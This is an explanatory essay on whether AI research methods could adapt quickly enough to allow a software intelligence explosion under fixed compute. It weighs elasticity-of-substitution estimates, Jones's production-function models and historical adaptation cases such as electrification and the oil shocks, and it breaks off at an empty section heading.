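# Whether AI research methods can adapt within the timescale of a software intelligence explosion

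## The disagreement and the terms needed to follow it

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve their own algorithms while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Forecasters are interested in it because it could be over in months, since it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories, which take years to build, and a new algorithm can be used the day someone finds it.

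The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers find out what works by training models, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as much cognitive labor but no more chips, it might have far more good ideas than it could test. In ordinary industries, a large increase in one input tends to help little at first and more later, once firms have adapted their methods to it. Much therefore depends on how long AI research would take to adapt. An explosion would have to rely on existing methods if adapting takes years, but the period in which methods stay fixed would be very short if automated researchers can adapt them in weeks.

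### What AI research consumes

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson trace AI progress to two sources in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. One source is more computing power, usually with more data. GPT-3, for example, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. The other is better software, which they define as nearly everything except the hardware. It includes network architecture, training algorithms, the choice of data, fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training that adjusts a model's behavior), prompting, and "scaffolding", the ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work with other models. If the number of chips is fixed, progress has to come from software.

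Algorithmic efficiency measures part of software progress. It is the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that this efficiency doubled about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. *Effective training compute* is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so doubling the efficiency increases it as much as doubling the number of chips.

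Research into better software requires cognitive labor, the thinking done by people or AI systems, and research compute, the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different rule for adjusting a network's weights would speed up training. Devising and coding the rule takes labor. Testing it takes compute, because the researcher has to train one model with the old rule and another with the new one, which may occupy chips for anywhere from an hour to several weeks.

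Writers on the subject use the word "compute" for more than one of the jobs chips do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it only for the chips that run automated researchers, AI systems that do the work of human ones. It leaves aside experimental compute, the chips used to run experiments, as a possible separate bottleneck. The distinction matters because better software lets a chip run more automated researchers, so labor could multiply on fixed hardware, but writers disagree about whether better software also gets more useful experiments out of a chip.

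### The explosion and its timetable

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report explains the feedback loop with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the pair write the next three papers in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster. If each takes three times as many, the pair need three months to write six papers, the doubling after that takes four and a half months, and the process fizzles out. At the tipping point, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The example assumes that papers require only labor and that researchers never have to wait for chips. The compute objection starts from that omission.

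In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI that AI could "not yet" automate AI research and development.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson defines the explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) in under a year, without more hardware. He gives this a 10–40% chance. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they attribute half of that progress to software, or half an order of magnitude a year. Five orders of magnitude is therefore about five years of AI progress at the recent overall rate, and about ten years of progress from software alone. To meet Davidson's definition,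 software would have to improve at about ten times its recent pace, averaged over the year.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts on the day an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labor. They guess that this immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on whether the gains from better software outrun the growing difficulty of finding more. They ran their model many times over a range of guesses and got roughly a 60% chance that three or more years of overall AI progress would fit into one year, and a 40% chance that they would fit into four months. Three years is the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The chance of ten or more years of progress is about 20% for one year and 10% for four months.

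This forecast is best read as a timetable for a world in which research methods adapt more or less immediately. Because it assumes this, it cannot settle how fast they adapt. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute measures how easily one can replace the other, and the model sets it to 1, the flexible long-run value, from the first day. The guess about the initial speed-up does draw partly on researchers' opinions about bottlenecks. The model also assumes that nobody stops to run safety checks or take legal advice.

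Still, a three-year change of methods, which would be fast for most industries, would finish after the year in question was over. Companies can gain some time by starting to adapt while AI does only part of the research. In one variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden have AI's contribution grow gradually over five years.

### How the formula produces a ceiling

Economists often describe the way two inputs combine with the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. In Davidson's Forethought note it takes this form:

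$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

K is research compute, L is cognitive labor and Y is the pace of software progress, each expressed as a multiple of its present level. The weight α determines the relative importance of compute and labor. Davidson sets it at 0.5, which assumes that 1% more compute and 1% more labor would increase the pace of progress equally today.

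The disagreement depends on the value of ρ (rho), which is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma): ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of labor to compute by σ percent. When σ is below 1, and ρ is therefore negative, the inputs are called gross complements, and a shortage of one eventually limits output. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), explain how each case could arise in AI research. Labor might replace compute because careful researchers choose and design their experiments better and so need fewer of them. Or the two might be complements because every idea, however clever, eventually has to pass a test that uses a lot of compute.

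The ceiling is the value Y approaches when K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labor increases; at ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold rise in labor reduces it to 0.063. As L^ρ approaches zero, Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(1/|ρ|). The ceiling is therefore 2^2.5, or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32, for ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), so progress rises with the square root of labor and has no ceiling.

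Speed of software progress relative to today, with research compute fixed:

| ρ | σ | 10× labor | 1,000× labor | 100,000× labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | no limit |

With ten times the labor, ρ hardly matters. With a thousand times the labor, progress is 4.9 times as fast in the top row and nearly 32 times as fast in the bottom one. Davidson's definition requires about ten times the recent pace for a year. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is below that, so no number of automated researchers would be enough. At ρ = −0.2 a thousandfold rise in labor is barely enough, with no margin to offset ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. (Labor would keep growing as the software improved, so the pace could still climb some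 way towards 32 times the recent pace.) Differences in ρ small enough that economists struggle to measure them in any industry can therefore decide whether there is an explosion or just a few years of fast progress.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. At ρ = −0.4, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 3.6, and reducing the weight to 0.4 raises the ceiling to 9.9.

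The figures on the right-hand side of the table are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Davidson points out that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while the table extrapolates the same curve to factors of a thousand and more. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The plain formula doesn't account for people getting in each other's way, either. It gives a speed-up of 30 for 900 times the labor at ρ = 0. Davidson and Houlden, in their Forethought paper, get 15 after applying a penalty to the part of the increase that comes from additional copies working in parallel.

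Another question is what K should stand for. Davidson argues in the Forethought note that the scarce input is experiments, and that efficient algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If a laboratory needs half as much compute to train a model of a given capability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips, so the input can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are near-frontier experiments, test runs whose size is a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the largest training runs. Greater efficiency does not increase the number of these, because their size is a share of the chips. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments instead. A second reply is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the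 largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

The historical reply gives some reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are a rigid bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a sudden, large increase in labor, because the supply of AI chips grew throughout that decade and laboratories could run more and more experiments of every smaller size.

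### Two answers about adaptation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the post that Davidson set out to answer. They say they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they turn to other parts of the economy, giving the example of an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. They write that this value would be enough for any software-only singularity to fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

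Erdil and Barnett do not show the calculation. Davidson's ceiling is his attempt to reconstruct it. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5, or about 6 if ρ is rounded to −0.4, as he does. They also observe that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields they have looked at, each at about three to four times a year. They take this as a sign that compute contributes to progress, but concede that it cannot show how far labor could replace compute. They conclude that an explosion is unlikely by default, though they allow that the evidence is too poor to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

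Davidson's Forethought note lists objections to this, including one about the time adaptation takes. Most estimates of ρ cover short periods, such as the effect of extra labor on next year's output. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and the Cobb-Douglas case, with ρ = 0, describes long-run growth well. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that firms cannot make good use of an influx of labor until they invent production processes suited to it.

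Applied to AI research, the argument is that the arrival of millions of automated researchers would at first speed up progress only modestly, because laboratories would still work as they did when researchers were scarce. Erdil and Barnett would be right for as long as that lasted. The automated researchers would then redesign the research process around abundant thinking and scarce chips, which would remove the hard ceiling. Elsewhere in the economy such a redesign takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AIs could do it in "days or weeks". In that case, an observer would barely notice the short run and would measure a ρ close to 0.

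An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person gets through a year of thought in 12 days, which supports Davidson's conjecture that the redesign could take "days or weeks". But only part of the redesign is thought. To learn whether small training runs predict the results of large ones, someone has to do some large runs, and how long those take depends on the speed of the chips. Davidson gives no estimate of how much of the work is of this kind. He makes the conjecture in a note labelled as rough, and he does not rest everything on it. His final guess is that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and he thinks exactly 0 is probably a bit too high. On that guess, there may well be a ceiling, at 32 times today's pace or higher.

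Erdil and Barnett do not state an adaptation period. Their Epoch AI post applies an elasticity of 0.7, taken from ordinary manufacturing, to a takeoff that might last months. They implicitly assume either that AI research could not change its methods in time or that changing them would not help much, but we cannot tell which from that figure.

Other writers come closer to an explicit claim. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that raising the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is itself a research problem, subject to the same constraints as any other, but he gives no figure in years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for fixed lags "of a few years" between a rise in AI research effort and the resulting technological progress, and treats them as delaying the acceleration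 rather than preventing it. However, these lags are for technology in general and might not apply to a laboratory whose product is code.

A CES function with negative ρ describes a chain that is as strong as its weakest link. Davidson argues that AI research may instead offer several separate routes to better systems, and that a company needs only one that does not run short of chips. In that case, the relevant value of ρ is the one for the most favorable route. He also mentions an extreme case in which an infinite number of AIs replace the computer by working through the mathematics of a neural network in their heads. This case shows that the ceiling cannot be an absolute law, but he acknowledges that it has no practical use, so the argument has to rest on routes that a real company could take.

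### What adapting could mean

Manufacturing is of little help here because a washing-machine factory, Davidson's example, has nothing that clearly corresponds to running an experiment at a smaller scale. The most concrete descriptions come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked what the 900-fold increase in labor would do if the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and their guesses at the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. They disagreed a good deal about the possible remedies.

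Some changes require hardly any new knowledge, and a company could presumably make them within days of getting the labor. Automated researchers could watch every experiment and stop it once the important result was in. They could also check the code for errors beforehand, though the gain looks modest for large experiments, since teams usually try the code at a small scale first and find most of the errors there. One interviewee used "bug" more broadly, to include misunderstanding the question, running a perfectly good experiment and then realizing that it was the wrong one. This researcher thought avoiding all of those would save a great deal. Analyzing each run more thoroughly is another quick change. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson imagine AIs that study each result in depth and combine it with all earlier results.

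The benefit of designing and choosing experiments better is harder to assess. One researcher in the Forethought interviews thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that abundant labor might make it possible to pick more of those few. Another thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could become at it. An AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can, but this second researcher doubted that past experiments are much of a guide to where to go next.

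The argument that research methods can adapt relies mostly on smaller experiments. If each experiment uses a thousandth of the compute, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. As a precedent, Eth and Davidson note in the Forethought report that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models it had trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant labor would also make small experiments easier to run, because the main constraint on them at present is the time people spend coding them.

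Some methods work only at large scale. The Forethought interviews give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested ideas only on models the size of GPT-2 could have rejected it. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing at the smallest scale that is still informative, but that scale may differ between techniques, and finding it takes larger runs.

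Research could also shift towards methods that need few large experiments, such as prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's compute, and one interviewee thought it was limited more by talent than by chips. Another interviewee would have most of the new AI workforce write training data. The AIs would work on scientific problems as a bureaucracy with more collective ability than any single member, and the company could train the next generation on the record of their work. This plan would require fewer experiments, but it would still need a training run at the end.

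Eth and Davidson's Forethought report raises the most extreme possibility, which is that the field would abandon machine learning and design AI systems explicitly, like the hand-written programs of earlier decades. This would eliminate training runs, but it would also be a new research program whose length nobody can estimate, and it would barely count as an adaptation of existing methods.

Eth and Davidson accept that a company working around a shortage of chips may well advance more slowly than one with no shortage. Their key quantity is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If it is above 1, the doublings accelerate, as in the three-paper version of their toy example. Their best guess from past data is about 1 to 4. To account for the slowdown when hardware is fixed, they lower this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the fizzle.

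## How substitution and adaptation time behave in the rest of the economy

The idea that labor can replace a scarce input more easily once methods have changed comes from economics, and economists have spent decades trying to measure it. They studied factories, machines and fuel, so their results apply to AI research only by analogy. Davidson and the sceptics both argue from such results, but neither side says much about how far substitution improves or how long that takes.

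### Why substitution gets easier

The most familiar reason is that machines last. A firm can choose among many designs before it buys a machine, but once bought, the machine needs a fixed number of workers, and extra ones have nothing to do. Economists call this "putty-clay" capital because it is soft before the purchase and hard after it. When labor becomes cheap, an economy full of old machines responds little at first, then more as the machines wear out and firms buy different ones.

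Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, mentions this explanation but develops another, in which the firm's technique is rigid. A technique is an idea, much like a recipe, that specifies how much capital to use per worker and how much output will result. Doubling the number of workers without changing the recipe adds little output. A firm that wants to use a very different mix of inputs has to find a recipe suited to it.

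A tidier derivation comes from Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, which a journal published in 2005. Each technique *i* has two numbers, the output it gets from a unit of capital, *b*, and the output it gets from a unit of labor, *a*. Whichever input runs out first limits production:

$$Y = \min\{b_i K,\; a_i L\}$$

To apply this to AI research, let K be research compute and L be cognitive labor, with K, L, *a*, *b* and output all equal to 1 today. If labor rises to 100 and the technique stays the same, output is still 1, because all the compute is already in use. Suppose another technique has *b* = 10 and *a* = 0.1, so it gets ten times as much out of each chip but takes ten times as much labor per result. Nobody uses it today, because it would produce only 0.1, but with 100 units of labor it produces 10. A third technique, with *b*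 = 100 and *a* = 0.01, would be worth using once there were 10,000 units of labor, when it would produce 100. If the menu of techniques continues like this, so that doubling *b* always means halving *a*, the best available output is √(KL), which is the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, even though each technique uses compute and labor in fixed proportions.

Jones derives a menu of this shape from random search. Research turns up techniques whose *a* and *b* come from two independent Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of beating a threshold falls by the same proportion every time the threshold doubles, so excellent techniques are rare but there is no level at which they stop. Let the chance of beating a threshold *x* be proportional to x⁻ᵖ for *a* and to x⁻ᑫ for *b*. A technique can produce more than *y* only if both *bK* and *aL* exceed *y*, and the chance of that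 is proportional to KᑫLᵖy⁻⁽ᵖ⁺ᑫ⁾. After N research efforts the firm picks the best technique it has found for its inputs, and its expected output is

$$E[Y] = \mu\left(\gamma N K^{q} L^{p}\right)^{1/(p+q)}$$

where μ and γ are constants. The exponents on K and L add up to 1, so this is again a Cobb-Douglas function. Extra labor helps because it makes every technique's labor requirement easier to meet. Doubling L raises the chance that a given technique clears any given level of output by a factor of 2ᵖ, which is as good as having done 2ᵖ times as much research.

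The result holds without an enormous number of techniques when the input ratio varies moderately. In the 2003 paper, Jones simulated 300 techniques and found that the slope of log output against log capital was 0.336, close to the one third that the theory predicts.

However much labor is added, output cannot exceed K multiplied by the highest *b* found so far, so any finite stock of techniques puts a ceiling on output. Under Jones's assumptions, the highest *b* grows as N to the power 1/q, where N is the number of techniques. With q = 2, the value in the 300-technique simulation, about a hundred techniques are enough to cover a tenfold change in the ratio, but a thousandfold change takes about a million. In this model, the hard ceiling disappears only if research keeps adding techniques as labor grows.

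Jones's result depends mostly on the Pareto assumption, which he does not test on data about actual techniques. He adopts it partly because Samuel Kortum had shown that models of this kind need it to produce steady exponential growth. The model also does not determine how long adaptation takes. A firm switches techniques as soon as it finds a better one, but the search could take a week or a generation. In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Jones contrasts his "local" production function (one technique) and "global" production function (the whole menu of techniques) with other models that separate the short run from the long run.

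### What sets the length of the adaptation period

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, add the missing clock by making it costly to change technique. Their firm has a CES function with a low elasticity, and it can also choose how efficiently it uses each input:

$$Y = \left[(AK)^{\rho} + (BL)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

It can raise A, the efficiency of capital, only by giving up some of B, the efficiency of labor. The available combinations form a frontier, and the firm's technique is its position on that frontier, which they describe by the ratio θ = B/A. In the short run θ is fixed and the elasticity is simply 1/(1 − ρ). In the long run the firm has moved to the best θ for its new circumstances, and the elasticity is

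$$\sigma_{LR} = \sigma_{SR} + \frac{(1-\sigma_{SR})^2}{1-\sigma_{SR}-\eta}$$

Here η describes how the frontier bends when plotted in logarithms. If the frontier is a straight line, η is 0 and the long-run elasticity is 1, whatever the short-run value. If each further gain in one efficiency requires giving up a growing share of the other, η is negative and the long-run elasticity stays below 1. Starting from a short-run elasticity of 0.2, the long-run value is 0.6 when η is −0.8 and 0.4 when η is −2.4. So even a firm that has fully adapted may have limited ability to substitute, if the techniques it needs don't exist. León-Ledesma and Satchi mention a related result by Jakub Growiec, who replaced Jones's Pareto distributions with Weibull distributions, which produce fewer extreme values, and got a CES function in the long run.

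How long adaptation takes depends mainly on another parameter, τ (tau). A firm that changes θ by a proportion *g* in one quarter loses a share 1 − exp(−τg²/2) of that quarter's output. León-Ledesma and Satchi estimate τ at 19.5 from US data for 1948 to 2013, with a 90% range of about 15 to 24. At that value, a firm loses about 0.1% of a quarter's output if it changes θ by 1% in that quarter, and about 9% if it changes θ by 10%. Ten small changes lose far less output than one large change, so firms spread the change out. In the estimated model, the elasticity starts at 0.2 after a shock and rises towards 1 over 60 quarters, or 15 years.

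With a cost of this form, the time a firm takes to adapt grows roughly with the square root of τ. Suppose the full change takes 15 years. A firm that could do everything involved 30 times as fast, with no more disruption at any moment, would have a τ 900 times smaller and would need six months. Finishing in two weeks, within Davidson's "days or weeks", would require a τ about 150,000 times smaller. These figures only illustrate the scale of the claim, because the formula is for small shocks. For a huge shock, it would cap the cost of any change at one quarter's output, which implies that the firm could shut for three months and reopen fully adapted.

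The paper is weaker evidence for a long-run elasticity of 1 than it may look, because León-Ledesma and Satchi impose that value in their empirical model to match the long-run stability of the shares of income going to labor and capital. They choose the short-run value from a range of 0.1 to 0.3. The data do favor a model with slow technique choice over one with a single fixed elasticity, usually with a probability above 0.99. León-Ledesma and Satchi also tested how economists measure elasticities by generating artificial data from an economy with a short-run elasticity of 0.2 and a long-run elasticity of 1. An ordinary regression on these data gave an estimate of 0.6. An economist who saw only that estimate could easily conclude that the economy had a permanent elasticity of 0.6, when its elasticity actually rose from 0.2 to 1 as techniques adjusted.

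### How much easier it gets in practice

Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, tried to measure the long-run value directly. They used annual data from 1960 to 2005 on 35 industries that together make up the US economy, and estimated how much an industry cuts its capital per unit of output when capital becomes more expensive. Before estimating this, they applied a low-pass filter, a weighted average over neighboring years that removes short-term fluctuations and keeps cycles of eight years or more. These slower movements should be closer to the long-run response, because a firm that can't replace its machines this year may still do so over a decade.

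They estimate σ at 0.41 with the filter, 0.23 without it, and 0.19 when they keep only the fast movements. When they let each industry have its own elasticity and weight the results by capital, the estimates are 0.66 with the filter and 0.20 without it. Leaving in the short-lived variation therefore lowers the estimate by 40 to 70%. Davidson is right that short-run estimates understate how well firms can substitute in the long run, but the corrected values are still well below 1.

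Chirinko and Mallick find that their estimate hardly changes as they extend the filter's cutoff beyond eight years. This is evidence against the possibility, which León-Ledesma and Satchi's artificial economy makes plausible, that the true long-run value is 1 and firms take longer than eight years to reach it. If that were so, the estimate should keep rising as the filter admits only slower movements. Chirinko and Mallick also calculate that errors in measuring the price of capital would have to account for at least 60% of its variation to hide a true value of 1. Other choices change the estimate but don't bring it close to 1. It is 0.54 if they measure output as value added, and 0.33 if they compare capital with labor instead of output, which removes the effect of technology shocks.

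*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates how easily US manufacturers substitute between capital and labor by comparing plants in high-wage and low-wage areas. Local wage differences are persistent (the correlation between local wages in 1990 and in 2000 was 0.93), so plants have had a long time to adjust to them, and the comparison should show the long-run response. Using censuses of more than 180,000 manufacturing plants, the paper estimates an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within the average plant. The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because when wages rise, plants that use a lot of machinery can undercut the others and gain market share. This reallocation accounts for about a third of all substitution.

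The top of that range is the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett use for US manufacturing. Davidson's objection to short-run estimates mostly doesn't apply to this value, because it already includes most of the substitution that happens when plants rebuild or lose business to better-suited competitors. It leaves out invention, because all the plants in a given year have access to roughly the same national stock of technology, and comparing them can't show the effect of changing that stock. Oberfield and Raval model how inventors respond to the prices of labor and capital, and conclude that the elasticity including such inventions lies between their estimate and 1.

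The table below applies these elasticities to AI research, using the equal-weights ceiling from Davidson's formula, which is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Estimate | σ | Ceiling on the pace of software progress, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| Chirinko and Mallick, unfiltered annual data | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Chirinko and Mallick, cycles of eight years or more | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Chirinko and Mallick, separate industry values weighted by capital | 0.66 | 3.8 |
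| Chirinko and Mallick, six service-type industries | 0.86 | 64 |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing as a whole | 0.5–0.7 | 2–5 |

With σ at the main estimate of about 0.40, ρ is −1.5 and an unlimited supply of researchers would make progress about 1.6 times as fast as today. The corresponding figure for unfiltered data is 1.2. If AI research behaved like the average American industry, it would hardly matter whether laboratories adapted in a week or in ten years, because full adaptation would make progress only about a third faster. The speed of adaptation becomes decisive only if the long-run σ is at least 0.77, the lowest value at which an unlimited supply of researchers would reach the tenfold pace in Davidson's definition of an explosion.

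Chirinko and Mallick got a weighted elasticity of substitution of 0.86 for the kind of industries they expect to dominate a post-industrial economy: construction, transportation, communications, trade, services, and finance, insurance and real estate. At that value, a thousandfold increase in labor gives about 12 times today's pace. A laboratory writing code may well have more in common with these industries than with a steelworks. But they describe the exercise as informal, and the result depends heavily on which industries own most of the capital. When they count all 35 industries equally, the average is only 0.42.

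Davidson's evidence that the long-run elasticity is near 1 is indirect. He cites the good fit of the Cobb-Douglas function, which rests on the fairly stable shares of income that labor and capital have received in the United States and Britain. As León-Ledesma and Satchi explain, stable shares require either an elasticity of 1 or technical progress that always acts like an increase in the number of workers. With such progress, the shares would be stable even if the elasticity were permanently 0.4. Jones thinks progress is unlikely to be only of that kind, because the price of equipment such as computers has fallen so much that some progress must be making capital more productive too. He also shows that the shares are less stable than economists tend to assume. In 22 of 35 US industries, capital's share rose or fell significantly by at least a tenth of a percentage point a year between 1960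 and 1996. In agriculture it rose from about 25% to more than 40%.

### Small changes and ordinary workers

Davidson's two caveats, that the data cover only small changes in the input ratio and only ordinary workers, apply to all of these estimates.

The size of the change is a serious problem for both sides. Oberfield and Raval define their elasticity as the response to a small change in relative wages, and they deliberately avoid assuming any formula for the economy as a whole. Getting a ceiling from it requires assuming that the elasticity stays the same while labor grows a thousandfold. It might fall, as it does in Jones's model when the stock of techniques runs out, or it might rise, because nobody has had a reason to look for methods that use a thousand researchers per experiment. For most of the past century, labor became more expensive relative to machines, so engineers looked for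 ways to save labor. They had much less reason to look for ways to save machines by using many more people, which is what a laboratory short of chips would want.

The objection about ability weakens the sceptics' case more clearly. Oberfield and Raval treat a more skilled worker as the equivalent of several less skilled ones. That is reasonable for comparing wages in Ohio and Texas, but it means their method cannot detect skill that makes the other input more productive. In Jones's notation, a cleverer researcher might not only add to L but also raise *b*, the amount learned from each unit of compute, by choosing better experiments. Doubling *b* doubles the ceiling, even if substitution is impossible. With a σ of 0.40, researchers who learned 6.3 times as much from each experiment would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 10.

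The sixfold gain is more useful as a target than as a forecast, because the industrial evidence gives no reason to expect it or to rule it out. The evidence does suggest that the argument for an explosion should rest less on the number of automated researchers and more on their quality, since a low elasticity severely limits the value of adding researchers but not the value of better judgment. The estimates from Chirinko and Mallick and from Oberfield and Raval also cover the wrong pair of inputs for this question, which concerns labor and compute. Estimates for that pair at AI companies exist, but they have problems of their own.

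### How long adaptation has taken

Energy is in some ways a better comparison than machinery, because the scarce input is one that firms use up and cannot easily do without. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) estimated the elasticity of substitution between fossil fuel and a combination of capital and labor, using annual US data going back to 1949. It looked for the value that made the implied improvements in technology as smooth as possible from year to year, because technology does not usually change abruptly. The estimate was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. This means that within a year, an economy short of fuel can barely make up for it by adding workers and machines.

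Over longer periods, the economy could substitute away from fossil fuel a good deal. Fossil fuel's share of US income was about 3% in 1949. It jumped with the first oil shock in the 1970s, fell steeply between 1981 and the second half of the 1990s, and then rose again, with no obvious trend over the whole period. Hassler and colleagues conclude that an elasticity of 1 remains possible in the very long run. They attribute the greater long-run substitution to invention, because energy-saving technology improved strongly and persistently after prices rose. The later *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) likewise finds that energy-saving progress took off when the oil shocks hit, and that this implies significant substitution in the long run.

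The episode lasted about 25 years, counting from the first oil shock in 1973 to the late 1990s. That is a poor measure of how long adaptation took, because the price of fuel also fell after 1981, and when the short-run elasticity is so low, a lower price by itself reduces fuel's share of income. Adaptation also began long before it finished. The episode does show that there was almost no substitution at first, followed by a burst of invention aimed at the scarce input.

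Hassler and colleagues find that when energy-saving technology improved faster, technology that saves capital and labor tended to improve more slowly, as if the economy had a limited amount of inventive effort to divide. In their growth model, which includes this trade-off and a finite supply of fuel, consumption can keep growing, but only slowly, and fuel ends up taking close to half of all income, about ten times its postwar share. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) presents a version of the model for the whole world. The elasticity there is again near zero in the short run, but fuel's share of costs is fairly stable in the long run.

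The electric motor is the classic case of slow adaptation. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how American factories took about forty years to make good use of electricity. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they didn't reach half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

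Usable motors were available from the start, so very little of that delay was spent inventing them. Much of it came from old equipment that still worked. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and its owner had no reason to scrap a working engine and building. The rest of the delay came from learning how to use the motors well. Owners who did switch often put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts. Engineers and architects learned only later to give each machine its own motor, which let them build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

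In the energy case, by contrast, invention and the slow replacement of equipment seem to have worked together. A more efficient boiler design saves no fuel until an old boiler wears out and is replaced. Casey (2017) includes both in a model of US energy use, with putty-clay equipment (its energy efficiency is fixed once it is built) and inventors who respond to prices. Including both lets the model match the short-run and long-run elasticities.

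### Which of these delays a software laboratory would face

Most of the delay from replacing equipment would disappear, because the same AI chips can serve different research methods. A laboratory can use them for one large training run one day and a thousand small ones the next. It can also move them between research projects without waiting for customers to change suppliers, which is how a third of substitution in American manufacturing happens.

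A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would also lack one source of a factory's long-run flexibility, the ability to buy different machines. If the best research method when researchers are abundant needed chips with more memory or faster links between them, the laboratory would have to do without them. The relevant long-run elasticity is therefore that of a firm that can reorganize its work freely but cannot buy new equipment, and none of the estimates above isolates it.

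The part of learning that consists of spreading knowledge should be much faster. Thousands of factory owners had to discover separately, or hear from someone else, that a motor on every machine was better than one motor in the basement. An AI company could train one automated researcher in a new method and then copy that researcher. It would have no older employees to retrain and no shortage of experienced engineers. But the first researcher still has to run experiments to find out whether the method works, just as the first factory owners had to build and run a plant.

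Invention is harder to judge. A new research method, such as a rule for predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, is a technique in Jones's sense, and automated researchers could propose huge numbers of them. In his model, every research effort adds to the stock of techniques without using any of the scarce input, but in an AI laboratory, checking a proposed method may well take compute.

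The time needed to find new techniques depends enormously on how much compute it takes to test them. Suppose a thousandfold increase in labor requires roughly the million techniques from the earlier calculation, and each must be tested in a near-frontier experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run. A laboratory that used ten times the compute of that run on experiments every year could test a thousand techniques a year, so testing them all would take a thousand years. If thought or very small experiments could eliminate all but one in ten thousand, the remaining hundred would take about five weeks to test.

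## Models in which automated researchers set the pace of adaptation

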